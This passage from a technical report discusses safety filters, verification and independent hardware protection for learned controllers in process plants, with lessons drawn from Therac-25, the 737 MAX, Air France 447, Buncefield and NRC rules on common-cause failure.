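A safety filter usually leaves the learned controller in charge and changes its command as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) uses the condition

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

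where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the system may use up at most the fraction γ of its remaining margin.

For the vessel, let h = 13 − pressure, which keeps the edge 1 bar below the trip, and let γ = 0.2. Write u for the heating relative to what holds the pressure steady. At u = 1, full heating, the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a minute, at u = 0 it stays where it is, and at negative values it falls. Leave out the heat stored in the metal for now. At 12 bar, h is 1, so it must still be at least 0.8 a minute later. The pressure may rise by at most 0.2 bar, which limits u to 0.4. In general,

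u ≤ 0.4 × (13 − reading)

At 12 bar, the filter passes a policy command of 0.3 unchanged but reduces a command of 0.7 to 0.4. If the policy always commanded full heating, the pressure would rise from 12 to 12.2, 12.36 and 12.49 bar, in ever smaller steps, and never pass 13. Below 10.5 bar, the filter does not intervene.

γ determines how early the filter starts limiting the heating. With γ = 1, it would allow full heating up to 12.5 bar, which is faster but leaves no room for error in the model. With γ = 0.2, the pressure would not pass 13 bar even if the real heating were five times as strong as the model predicts. But if the model omitted a side reaction that added 0.1 bar a minute, and the policy kept demanding full heating, the pressure would settle at 13.5 bar. If the reaction added 0.2 bar a minute, the pressure would reach the trip point.

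A false measurement does more damage. Suppose the true pressure is 12 bar but the filter receives a constant reading of 10.5. It calculates a margin of 2.5 bar and allows full heating. If nothing stops the heating, the true pressure reaches the 14 bar trip point after 4 minutes and the relief valve's 16 bar setting after 8. The filter's log contains no interventions because it calculated that every command was safe. A trip with its own sensor stops the heating at 4 minutes, but one that uses the same false reading never activates.

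Several filters are designed to cope with false sensor readings. When the true state is uncertain, the filter in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* enforces the condition for every state that is plausible given the evidence. If the vessel had two sensors that read 12 and 10.5 bar, and either could be wrong, such a filter would limit u to 0.4. The vessel would then heat more slowly than necessary whenever the higher reading was the false one. The filter in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) kept a drone out of unsafe regions in tests while one of the drone's two sensor units was under attack.

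*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) also uses a history of recent commands and measurements. This history could expose the false constant reading of 10.5 bar, since a minute of full heating should have raised the reading to 11. An intruder who knew the process could avoid detection by falsifying every sensor's readings over time to fit the commands, much as Stuxnet used recorded readings to deceive human operators.

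### Predictive filters and what the guarantees assume

A barrier function for a complicated plant can be hard to find. Schoellig and colleagues describe an alternative, the predictive safety filter. For each command from the learned controller, the filter looks for a sequence of later commands that would keep the plant within its limits and bring it to a small region known to be safe. If such a sequence exists, the filter passes the command unchanged. Otherwise it finds the nearest command that has one.

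The heat stored in the vessel's metal shows the difference. Suppose a vessel is steady at 12 bar and the escape route is to shut the steam valve after one minute. Full heating would raise the pressure by 0.5 bar in that minute, and the stored heat would add 0.6 bar afterwards. The peak would be 13.1 bar, so the filter rejects the command. If both rises are proportional to u, the peak is 12 + 1.1u, and the filter allows u up to about 0.9. A related method called model predictive shielding simulates only one fixed backup policy, and switches to it if the learned controller's command would lead to a state from which that policy could not keep the system safe.

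Engineers can also use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to calculate in advance every state from which the plant can be kept safe. This method rules out the fewest safe states, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, two variables need a grid of 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Predictive filters avoid the grid but have to solve a planning problem at every step, which becomes harder when the plant's equations are nonlinear.

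Some designs do not strictly enforce their limits. Schoellig and colleagues explain that soft constraints permit temporary violations at a penalty, so the controller can still compute a command when no command meets every limit. In reinforcement learning, a common formulation only requires the expected total of violations to stay below a set threshold. A controller could meet that threshold and still let a vessel's pressure exceed 13 bar occasionally, so a buyer needs to find out which kind of limit a product enforces.

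| Limit | What has to be right | What would defeat it on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed clamp | The chosen number | A cap taken from a simulator that understates the heating |
| Simplex | The region of attraction, the readings and the safe controller | A false reading of 10.5 bar, or a jammed steam valve |
| Barrier function | The model of the next step and the readings | A false reading, or a large heat source missing from the model |
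| Predictive filter | The model over the whole escape route, the readings, and an answer in time | A false reading, or more stored heat than the model contains |

All four also need an intact computer and a valve that responds to its commands. An intruder who can change the filter's program can delete the limit, and the mathematical proof does not cover that case.

### Verifying and repairing a controller

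A learned controller would need fewer restrictions in service if engineers could prove in advance that it always keeps the plant in the safe region. The usual method is reachability analysis. Starting from all permitted initial states, software calculates the set of states the plant could reach after one step, then after two, and so on, slightly enlarging each set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe in the model. If one does, the plant may be able to reach that state, or the state may be in the set only because the set was enlarged.

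In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) also repair controllers that fail this analysis. They use learned controllers that divide the possible states into cells and give one fixed command in each. When the analysis finds a possible accident, their program works backwards to the last point where a different command would have avoided it, changes the command in the cells concerned, and runs the analysis again. The rest of the controller stays unchanged, whereas retraining can alter its behaviour everywhere.

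The smallest test was a cruise control with two state variables, the distance to the car in front and the relative speed. The program repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for all time. The repairs took about 19 seconds on average when the program was given only the states that counted as a collision. It also certified three controllers for a simulated two-dimensional docking manoeuvre over more than 850 steps. The slowest took a little over an hour and involved changes to 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of 1% of the total.

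In the third test, a car steering past obstacles, the original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the proof-based analysis found a possible one after three steps. The repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether those cells contained rare real failures or were flagged only because the method is conservative.

The example vessel, with one pressure and perhaps one metal temperature, is about as small a system as the cruise control, but the crude oil unit at Kawasaki has 930 sensors. Kresse and colleagues call larger systems the most important remaining challenge, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex-style protection in service because complete verification of realistic systems is not yet feasible. A proof also applies only to the model, so if the model is wrong,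 a dangerous controller could be certified as safe.

Modares and colleagues reduce dependence on a model by calculating a controller and its certificate directly from recorded data. In their simulations, the certified safe regions were up to 4.1 times larger than those from an existing method, so a controller could use more of the plant's real operating range. Engineers still have to know the mathematical form of the plant's nonlinear terms and the largest possible disturbance. Falsified records could invalidate the certificate, as they could for other controllers designed from data.

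A controller that keeps learning in service is even harder to certify. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) considers a device that may be healthy or worn. Strong commands produce more output, but on a worn device they use up a fixed thermal margin. The controller can learn the device's condition only by issuing commands, and the most informative commands also use the most margin. It can safely collect only a limited amount of evidence, but it needs more as the run gets longer, because a longer run requires a smaller chance of error. It therefore has to treat the device as worn, and keeps losing output if the device is healthy. The problem disappears where the controller can repeat a safe and informative test, such as hard braking in a car. Many process limits cannot be tested this way, which is a reason to keep a policy fixed in service and update it after review.

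### Protection that does not share the software

Even with a correct filter, the owner depends on the filter's computer and measurements. Idaho National Laboratory has developed cyber-informed engineering, in which engineers look for protection in the physical design. The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* sets out the principles and lists questions for engineers at each stage of a system's life. Lampe (2024), in *On the Application of Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, explains the reasoning with the usual formula, risk = likelihood × consequence. Passwords and firewalls make a successful attack less likely, but an intruder who gets past them can do everything the digital system can do. Engineering can reduce the consequence by limiting what that system can do.

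*Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) describes three kinds of engineered control. On the vessel, an engineer could replace the programmable trip with relays, add a relay trip beside it, or install a physical boundary, such as a plate with a narrow opening in the steam line. If the plate limited full heating to 0.2 bar a minute, then under the false reading of 10.5 bar the vessel would take 10 minutes to go from 12 bar to the trip point, instead of 4, and 20 minutes to reach the relief valve's setting. No software change could make the pressure rise faster, but the plate would also make every start-up take longer.

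**Separate sensors.** The outcome in the false-reading example depends on whether the trip has its own sensor. Lampe and Gold also suggest using three sensors with a two-out-of-three vote, which can outvote one bad reading. If the vessel's three sensors read 12, 12 and 10.5 bar, the system uses the 12 bar reading. This protects much less against an intruder if all three are smart sensors configured from one workstation, because whoever controls the workstation can change two of them and decide the vote.

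**Hard-wired trips and mechanical devices.** A pressure switch on the vessel could break the circuit that holds the shut-off valve open. If engineers set it at 14.5 bar, slightly above the programmable trip, it would act only when that trip had failed, and it would have 3 minutes to stop the heating before the relief valve opened. Marszal, in *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants*, lists other common safeguards that a cyberattack can't reach:

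- pressure relief devices
- mechanical overspeed trips, which stop a turbine that spins too fast
- check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction
- motor monitoring devices
- relays that monitor the current in an instrument's circuit

An engineer has to check the model the plant bought, because a device's name doesn't guarantee that it belongs on the list. Lampe observes that protection relays in power grids increasingly contain digital functions, and the attackers in Poland disabled some.

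**Physical switches.** Some settings can move from software to hardware. Lampe and Gold give the example of a motor drive that engineers configure with small switches on its casing instead of through an application, so changing the settings requires someone at the equipment. They concede that a person can still walk up to the drive and change them. A key switch protects less if the controller's software reads the key's position and decides whether to accept a new program. The hidden access at Petro Rabigh worked in every position of the key. A switch that physically breaks the programming connection would not have this weakness, though staff could still leave it connected.

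A learned controller may benefit from the safety trip's pressure reading. A data diode could send that reading to the control system without giving the control system a path back. This would stop an intruder in the control system from reaching the trip through that link, but a drifting sensor would still give both the controller and the trip a wrong reading. Lampe and Gold advise engineers to make data read-only wherever nothing on the network needs to write it. That helps against false messages, but it is a software setting, so someone who can reprogram the controller can reverse it.

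*GURU* reports that the main common-cause concern with digital control in nuclear plants is a software fault in every identical copy, and that the established defence is diversity of design. Two safety controllers from different makers are less likely to contain the same flaw, though one stolen password may still give access to both. With a learned controller, the policy and the safety filter must also not rely on the same simulator. If engineers derive the filter's heating rate from a test on the real vessel, an error in the simulator used to train the policy will not affect both.

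### A hazard review that includes attackers

Engineers need a way to find where protection independent of the controller is missing. Hazard studies often leave out combinations of failures because they seem too improbable, but an attacker can cause those failures together. *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025) advises analysts to use failure statistics only for safeguards an attacker can't reach and to give "no or low credit" to the rest.

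The security review that ISA describes applies a similar test to each row of an existing hazard study. Marszal works through one row, for a reactor in which hydrogen removes impurities from a chemical. The reaction releases heat, so cool hydrogen flows in between the catalyst beds. If that flow stops, the next bed gets hotter, the reaction speeds up and releases more heat, and the reactor or its outlet pipe can fail.

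| Part of the row | Entry | Can an intruder reach it through software? |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The control loop for the cool hydrogen fails with its valve shut | Yes, by closing the valve from the distributed control system |
| Two safeguards | Operators respond to alarms | Yes, by disabling the alarms and freezing the display at its last good value |
| One safeguard | A programmable trip | Yes, by holding its output in the normal state |
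| Consequence | Release and fire, with one possible death | Not applicable |
| Result | An intruder could cause the whole accident | Security level 2 needed |

A learned controller for the hydrogen flow would not change the answers. It would give an intruder another way to produce the cause, and its safety filter would be another software safeguard. The filter could still prevent many accidental upsets, so the owner might reasonably credit it in the ordinary hazard study but not in this one.

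Marszal then supposes that the same failure could release a toxic cloud and kill several people outside the plant. The required security level rises from 2 to 4, the highest, which most plants could not reach without difficult and expensive changes. A relief valve can't stop the reaction, and a stronger vessel would not help because the temperature has no upper limit. His solution is an analogue copy of the trip. A second temperature element and transmitter send a current to a relay. At the trip temperature, the relay cuts power to the solenoid that holds the trip valve in its normal position, and the valve closes even if an intruder has frozen the programmable trip.

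With the copy in place, the review sets no security requirement for this accident, which is lenient because the two trips share parts. Their temperature elements sit in the same protective tube and they operate the same valve, so a damaged tube or a jammed valve could defeat both. Either fault could occur without an intruder, but an intruder could wait for one or happen to attack during one. For a hazard that could kill people outside the plant, a separate valve would be worth considering, and the programmable trip should still have good security.

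The review also needs repeating during operation. Wright and colleagues found that most hazard analysis takes place during design and gives little guidance for later operation, when attackers' methods change. With a learned controller, a new version of the policy can also behave differently in conditions that the review covered. Wright and colleagues compared six methods of hazard analysis with the twelve principles of cyber-informed engineering, and none of the six dealt with supply chains or organisational culture. The supply-chain gap matters for a policy that a vendor trains outside the plant, since a review that begins with the plant's own equipment may never examine the vendor's data or simulator.

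Programmable trips that remain in service also need inspection. In *Why Cybersecurity Belongs in Every Process Hazard Analysis* (Chemical Processing, 2026), Matt Pike, who sells security services for Rockwell Automation, lists warning signs of a compromised safety system: unexpected changes to its logic, altered trip settings, and changes outside normal working hours. Staff can look for these signs only if they have a trustworthy record of the approved settings.

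### What independent protection costs

Every added trip can shut the plant down when nothing is wrong. If the vessel's programmable trip and a new pressure switch each caused one false trip every ten years, and either could close the valve, the plant would have a false trip every five years. False trips reduce production and can tempt staff to bypass the device. Lampe says engineers should ask about such workarounds for any engineered control.

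Voting reduces false trips. If three sensors each gave a false high reading once in ten years and each took a day to repair, two would be wrong at once by chance about once in 6,000 years. But if 5% of the false readings had a cause that affected all three sensors, such as a calibration mistake, there would be a false trip about once in 200 years. The owner also has to buy, calibrate and replace three sensors instead of one.

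Staff also have to test simple devices by hand. For a device whose hidden failures occur λ times a year, with a test every T years, the average probability of failure on demand is approximately

PFD = λ × T ÷ 2

If a relay trip fails unnoticed once in 50 years, its failure rate λ is 0.02 per year. Testing it every year gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, and testing it every five years gives 0.05. A programmable trip with the same failure rate that detected 90% of its faults immediately would have a PFD of about 0.001 with a yearly test. A relay is harder to attack but may therefore be less reliable against ordinary wear. This is a good argument for keeping the programmable trip and adding an analogue one beside it.

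A relay trip also leaves less information than a trip by a programmable safety system, because a bare relay only opens and can't record which sensor acted first or how fast the pressure was rising. Lampe warns that simplifying a design can reduce redundancy, reliability and the operators' view of the process. Engineers can restore part of that view by sending the relay's state out through a one-way link.

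Engineered controls are also hard to scale, because engineers design each one for a particular hazard. A firewall can cover hundreds of control loops, but a restriction plate designed for the vessel does not limit the reactor's hydrogen flow. Spending on engineered controls reduces risk most for accidents that have severe consequences and no safeguard outside software. On the storage tank that had only a programmable trip, an analogue float switch that failed one time in 20 would cut the overflows caused by a shared compromise from 100 to 5 per 100,000 years.

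Some hazards can't be controlled by adding a simple device. A relay can compare one temperature with one limit, but it can't easily determine whether a temperature is rising too fast for the current flow and composition. A trip that needs such a calculation has to stay in software, on its own computer with its own sensors and as few connections as possible. ISA accepts that a plant has to rely on cybersecurity measures where it isn't feasible to put a safeguard beyond an attacker's reach. If the accident is severe enough to require security level 4 and the plant can't reach it, the remaining option is to change the process, for example by keeping less of the dangerous material on site.

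## What aviation, nuclear power, medicine and chemical accidents teach

Software controlled radiation machines, aircraft and reactors long before anyone used a learned controller to run a distillation column. Investigators have explained in detail how several of these systems failed, and regulators and manufacturers changed their rules and designs in response. None of the accidents involved machine learning or an intruder, so their lessons need testing before a plant relies on them.

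### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by aiming a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and government records.

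The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks to keep the machine safe. Its computer only added convenience. AECL made the Therac-25's software responsible for more of these safety functions, decided not to duplicate all the hardware, and reused some older software. The Therac-20 turned out to have related faults, but nobody had noticed them because its interlocks had prevented injuries.

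One of the faults depended on timing. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within a few seconds. The software missed the correction because it was still setting up the magnets, and the machine fired a beam of X-ray strength with no target in its path. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54". The operator, used to frequent minor faults, pressed the key to continue.

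In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason. After the accidents, AECL added a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single unsafe pulse. Leveson and Turner describe this as an independent mechanism that protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors.

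The Therac-20's software had a good record because other equipment caught its mistakes. The same could be true of a learned controller that has run for years behind working interlocks, like the one at ENEOS Materials. Its record is evidence that the whole system works, interlocks included, so it doesn't justify removing them. An owner can learn more about the controller itself by counting every trip and every correction by the safety filter as a possible controller failure, even when the plant was unharmed.

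Leveson (2017) applies the same argument to reuse in *The Therac-25*. Software is safe or unsafe only in a particular system, so a program that was safe in one machine may be dangerous in another. A policy moved from one plant to a similar column at another site therefore needs a new review. Leveson and Turner also observe that most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. A learned controller's reward is part of its requirements. If the reward on the example vessel gives too little weight to high pressure, testing whether the policy earns a high reward will not reveal the mistake.

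### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and an assumption about pilots

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

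On 29 October 2018 the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's transport safety committee traced the error to a faulty calibration during an earlier repair. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain corrected it with a switch on the control column, and MCAS pushed again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed with 189 people on board. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after false readings from one sensor, killing 157.

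Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and counter it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced only the nose-down movement. On the real flights, the false reading that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and height displays disagree. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the electric motor that moves the tail, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

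In November 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the aircraft to fly again with new software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stops working if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and its movement of the tail is limited so that a pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The FAA also required simulator training.

The limit on how far MCAS can move the tail may be more useful for learned controllers than the second sensor, because it helps whatever caused the bad command, while comparing sensors helps only when one is wrong. On the vessel, a separate shut-off valve can always stop the steam, even if the policy opens its own steam valve. If an operator instead closes the policy's valve from the distributed control system, the policy's next command can open it again, so the "stop" button has to cut off the policy's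 commands.

Operators also need to know that an automatic function exists and what it can move. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a SANS survey in which 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands to control systems. Respondents were unsure about another 26%. According to the survey, the AI supplier, the cloud host and the automation vendor may each know part of the arrangement without any of them documenting whether the whole system can send commands.

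### Air France 447: a handover at the worst moment

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at about 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. Its three probes were of the same type and in the same air, so the ice affected them together. The autopilot disconnected because the measured speeds no longer matched, and the flight-control computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wing is at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

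One of the pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that valid speed readings had returned within about a minute, but that the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The stall warning probably added to the confusion. Its designers had made it ignore readings at very low speed, where they are unreliable, so the warning stopped when the aircraft slowed enough. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the speed rose and the warning came back.

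European regulators ordered airlines to replace probes of that type. The BEA recommended more training in stall recovery and in manual flying at high altitude, because neither co-pilot had practised handling unreliable airspeed readings at that height. In 2013 the FAA required airline pilots to practise stall recovery in simulators.

An automatic system is most likely to hand over control when its measurements conflict, and the person who takes over gets the same measurements. If the vessel's policy stopped because two pressure readings disagreed, the operator would first have to work out which one was wrong. The designers could make this easier by having the system shut the steam valve before it hands over and display the readings it rejected. They also need to decide what happens to the safety filter. If the filter runs on the policy's computer and stops when the policy does, the operator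 takes over a vessel with fewer limits than before, much as the Air France crew lost their stall protection along with the autopilot. A filter that also checked manual commands would have to run on a different computer.

### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a switch that did not work

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London. The UK regulators for major hazards explain in *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011) that the tank's level gauge stuck at about 3 am, when the tank was roughly two-thirds full. The operators' screen showed a steady level. The ordinary high-level alarms used the same gauge, so they did not sound.

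A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the petrol came close to the top. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but site staff had not fitted the padlock because nobody had made its purpose clear to them. The tank overflowed at about 5:37 am. The vapour exploded at 6:01 and injured 43 people.

The gauge at Buncefield had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and the staff had come to accept this. Investigators later recommended that the overfill system be physically and electrically separate from the gauge, and that operators maintain and test it as safety equipment. The overfill switch at Buncefield already had its own sensor, so separation alone would not have prevented the accident.

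A learned controller could make this kind of neglect harder to notice, because fewer real upsets would test the trip. If the vessel's ordinary control fails once in ten years, an upset tests the trip about that often. If a learned controller failed only once in 50 years, a broken trip could go unnoticed for decades unless staff tested it on schedule.

A program that compared the flow into the tank with the gauge could also have raised an alarm more than two hours before the overflow. Petrol was entering at about 550 cubic metres an hour, so ten minutes of pumping should have raised the contents by about 90 cubic metres. The program would not have replaced the switch, since it would depend on the flow meter and the control system, but a model that only checks measurements and gives no commands can still make a plant safer.

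### The nuclear rule on common-cause failure

The US nuclear regulator began asking reactor makers about failures with a shared cause in 1969. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), adopted a policy for digital protection systems in 1993. Applicants had to analyse each accident in the plant's safety report as if a common fault had disabled the system. If the fault could disable a safety function, the NRC required a different ("diverse") means of performing either that function or another function that would protect the plant.

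NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guidance its reviewers use, gives the reasoning. Most digital systems are too complex to test fully, so a design fault common to every redundant channel can stay hidden until an unusual condition triggers it. Engineers can't predict how likely this is with traditional design analysis, but they can still work out what would happen to the plant.

On 25 May 2023 the Commission approved a revision, and Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, issued the text to staff. It has four points:

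1. The applicant assesses the plant's layers of defence and their diversity, in as much depth as the risk of the digital system calls for.
2. The applicant analyses each assumed common-cause failure with realistic calculations, a risk-informed approach, or both.
3. The applicant shows that the failure is reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it is not significant for risk. Measures other than diversity can now count. If the failure is significant and those measures are not shown to be adequate, a diverse means is still compulsory.
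4. The main control room has independent and diverse displays and controls for the most important safety functions, or the plant has another approach that is as safe.

The third point is the main change, because it lets a plant owner argue that a second, different system is unnecessary when a common-cause failure would add little risk. That argument needs an estimate of how likely the failure is. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) reports that the reliability of these systems remains hard to quantify because operating experience is limited.

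Leveson rejects such estimates for software altogether. In every software-related accident she had studied over 30 years, she writes, someone had used a probabilistic assessment to convince managers that the accident could not happen. This is limited evidence, because she studied accidents and would not have come across the assessments that were right. She proposes instead the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test. Before the programme began, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. Over the next 54 years, it lost none of the submarines in the programme, though other improvements in that time may account for some of the difference.

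For a learned controller, the details of the NRC's guidance are at least as useful as the agency's policy. Its reviewers do not accept two parts of a system as diverse if they share a power supply, memory, communication module, or engineering or maintenance tool whose failure could affect both. On the vessel, that test would flag a shared engineering workstation, and it could naturally extend to a simulator that engineers used for both the learned policy and the trip. When a minor system connects to a more important one, reviewers hold the connected system to the standard of its most important part. A plant that applied this rule would have a strong reason to keep the learned policy's computer off the safety network.

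The guidance also allows an applicant to rule out a common fault by testing alone, but only after testing every combination and sequence of inputs. A very small policy might meet this criterion. Suppose the vessel's policy has no memory and receives the pressure and its rate of change, each with 2,000 possible values. At a million cases a second, a computer could test all 4 million cases in four seconds. Adding the accumulated error as a third input, also with 2,000 values, would make 8 billion cases, which would take a little over two hours. The engineers would also need a way to decide whether each answer was right, and would have to repeat the test after every retraining. A policy with hundreds of inputs could not meet the criterion.

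The NRC proposed wider changes on 1 July 2026. One of its general design criteria for reactors limits connections between protection and control systems. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, applicants could justify departures from these criteria within a licence application instead of requesting a separate exemption. The NRC hoped to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The change would make departures easier to request, and how much separation remains would depend on what NRC reviewers accept.

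### How long an operator needs

Hazard analysts often rely on a person to step in when automation fails. At full heating, the vessel's operator has only 4 minutes between the alarm and the trip. The Petro Solutions gives 10 to 15 minutes as the usual minimum for crediting a control-room response as a safeguard.

Lowering the alarm setpoint does not solve the problem. At 0.5 bar a minute, the pressure rises 5 bar in ten minutes, so the alarm would have to sound at 9 bar, which is below the vessel's normal pressure. Even an operator who spotted the policy's first wrong command at 10 bar would have only 8 minutes to respond. For this fault, the vessel needs an automatic response or a physical change that slows the heating.

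| Situation | Time | What people had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, Boeing's assumption | Seconds | The nose-down movement alone |
| Vessel at full heating, alarm to trip | 4 minutes | One alarm |
| Air France 447, autopilot disconnection to impact | 4 minutes 23 seconds | Conflicting speeds, then a warning that came and went |
| Usual minimum for a control-room response | 10 to 15 minutes | A clear alarm |
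| Buncefield, stuck gauge to overflow | About 2½ hours | A steady level, with no alarm |

Buncefield's operators had by far the most time to respond but could do the least with it, because time is useful only after people receive a signal they can recognise and believe.

The NRC's guidance on crediting manual action requires the applicant to show, through a human factors evaluation, that people can do the job reliably in the time available. It sets no single number of minutes. The displays and controls must be unlikely to fail from the same cause as the automatic system, and the manual control should connect downstream of the equipment that may have failed. On the vessel, the hand valve in the steam pipe would meet that last condition, but a button on the control system's screen would not.

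A person can review each command of a learned controller only if the commands are far enough apart. Operators at ENEOS Materials had about 15 minutes between adjustments to consider a recommendation. If a controller issued a command every second, the operator could only watch for a bad trend. The owner should test how quickly operators notice such a trend before counting their supervision as a separate protection layer.

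### Running the plant by hand

After a successful takeover, someone has to keep the plant running or shut it down safely. ENEOS operators used to make about 96 routine adjustments a day across all shifts, or 35,000 a year, but the learned controller now makes them. Experienced staff may remember how, but a person who joined after 2022 may have had little chance to learn, and managers have little reason to schedule practice when the controller performs well.

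SANS (2026) presented its ninth annual survey of industrial security in November. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could maintain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Only 15% said they fully could, 34% said partly, and 40% did not know.

Security chiefs in the same survey were much more confident, though SANS cautions that this group was small. All of those who answered expected their plants to keep running through a complete failure of office IT, and 62% expected to get by temporarily on manual controls. They also said that their practice exercises required IT security staff in 83% of cases, but only in 58% of cases required the plant managers and front-line engineers and operators who would have to run the plant.

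An earlier SANS survey found that 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident. The two results are compatible because such a plan may cover only a few hours, and a plant can practise it without finding out whether it would last two days.

The 15% figure is the share of plants that could continue production, and all the answers are self-assessments. The other 85% would not necessarily have an accident, since someone can shut off the vessel's steam and leave it to cool. A town's water supply or its heating in January cannot be stopped so easily, so the loss of manual skill is itself a hazard there.

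Recovery also depends on what people remember. In the SANS survey, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe risk. In Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring* (2026), Shankar Somasundaram, whose company Asimily keeps inventories of industrial devices, describes plants that had a controller's backup but had lost the engineer who knew the reasons for its settings, so nobody could confirm that the restored settings were still right. No engineer chooses a neural network's individual weights, so a plant that uses one needs records of the training data, the reward and the test results instead.

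SANS recommends testing recovery plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). A plant with a learned controller could also run regular shifts without the controller. These shifts would reduce the energy savings, and the first few may be clumsy, but they would show whether operators can still run the plant by hand.

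### Telling a fault from an attack

Suppose the vessel's screen shows a steady 9.5 bar while the policy opens the steam valve fully. The sensor may have frozen, an intruder may be sending a false reading, or the policy may be making an odd but harmless move. The alarm's separate sensor can show that the reading is wrong, but not why. If an intruder could also alter that sensor's reading, the operator would see two matching false readings.

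Partial failures can be harder to understand than total ones. The NRC warns that if an emergency cooling system only partly starts while the display indicates success, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if no signal had gone out. An attacker could deliberately create that combination to delay the response.

Even without an intruder, experts can settle on the wrong cause. Leveson and Turner list AECL's responses to a series of overdoses. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a small position switch, changed it, and told users that the machine was safer. In February 1986 it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose there had been impossible. After the first overdose at Tyler in March, it suggested an electrical problem at the hospital. The hospital found none and put the machine back into use on 7 April, and the machine overdosed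 another patient four days later.

Petro Rabigh also restarted after an unexplained shutdown, with the intruders still in its network. In both cases, stopping the equipment was right, but restarting it without knowing why it had stopped was a mistake. An operator at the vessel can shut off the steam without knowing whether a fault or a person opened the valve. The operator needs to know which it was before restarting, because replacing a broken sensor does not remove an intruder.

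Before restarting, staff can copy the logs, compare the trip settings and the policy file with approved versions, and test the suspect sensor against a gauge that has no network connection. Some causes will stay unknown, and a refinery can't stay shut indefinitely while people look for them. Restarting with the policy switched off and the trip just tested would at least limit the harm from a wrong diagnosis, although it depends on the operators being able to run the plant without the policy.

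### Where the analogies fail

Unlike faults, people respond to countermeasures. Ice did not adapt to the new airspeed probes, but 58% of respondents in the survey on AI threats that Help Net Security reports said they had seen malware that adapts to evade detection in industrial systems, though they may have used that label loosely. A second sensor makes MCAS much safer if one sensor is badly calibrated, but a second sensor on a plant network adds little protection against an intruder who can falsify both readings.

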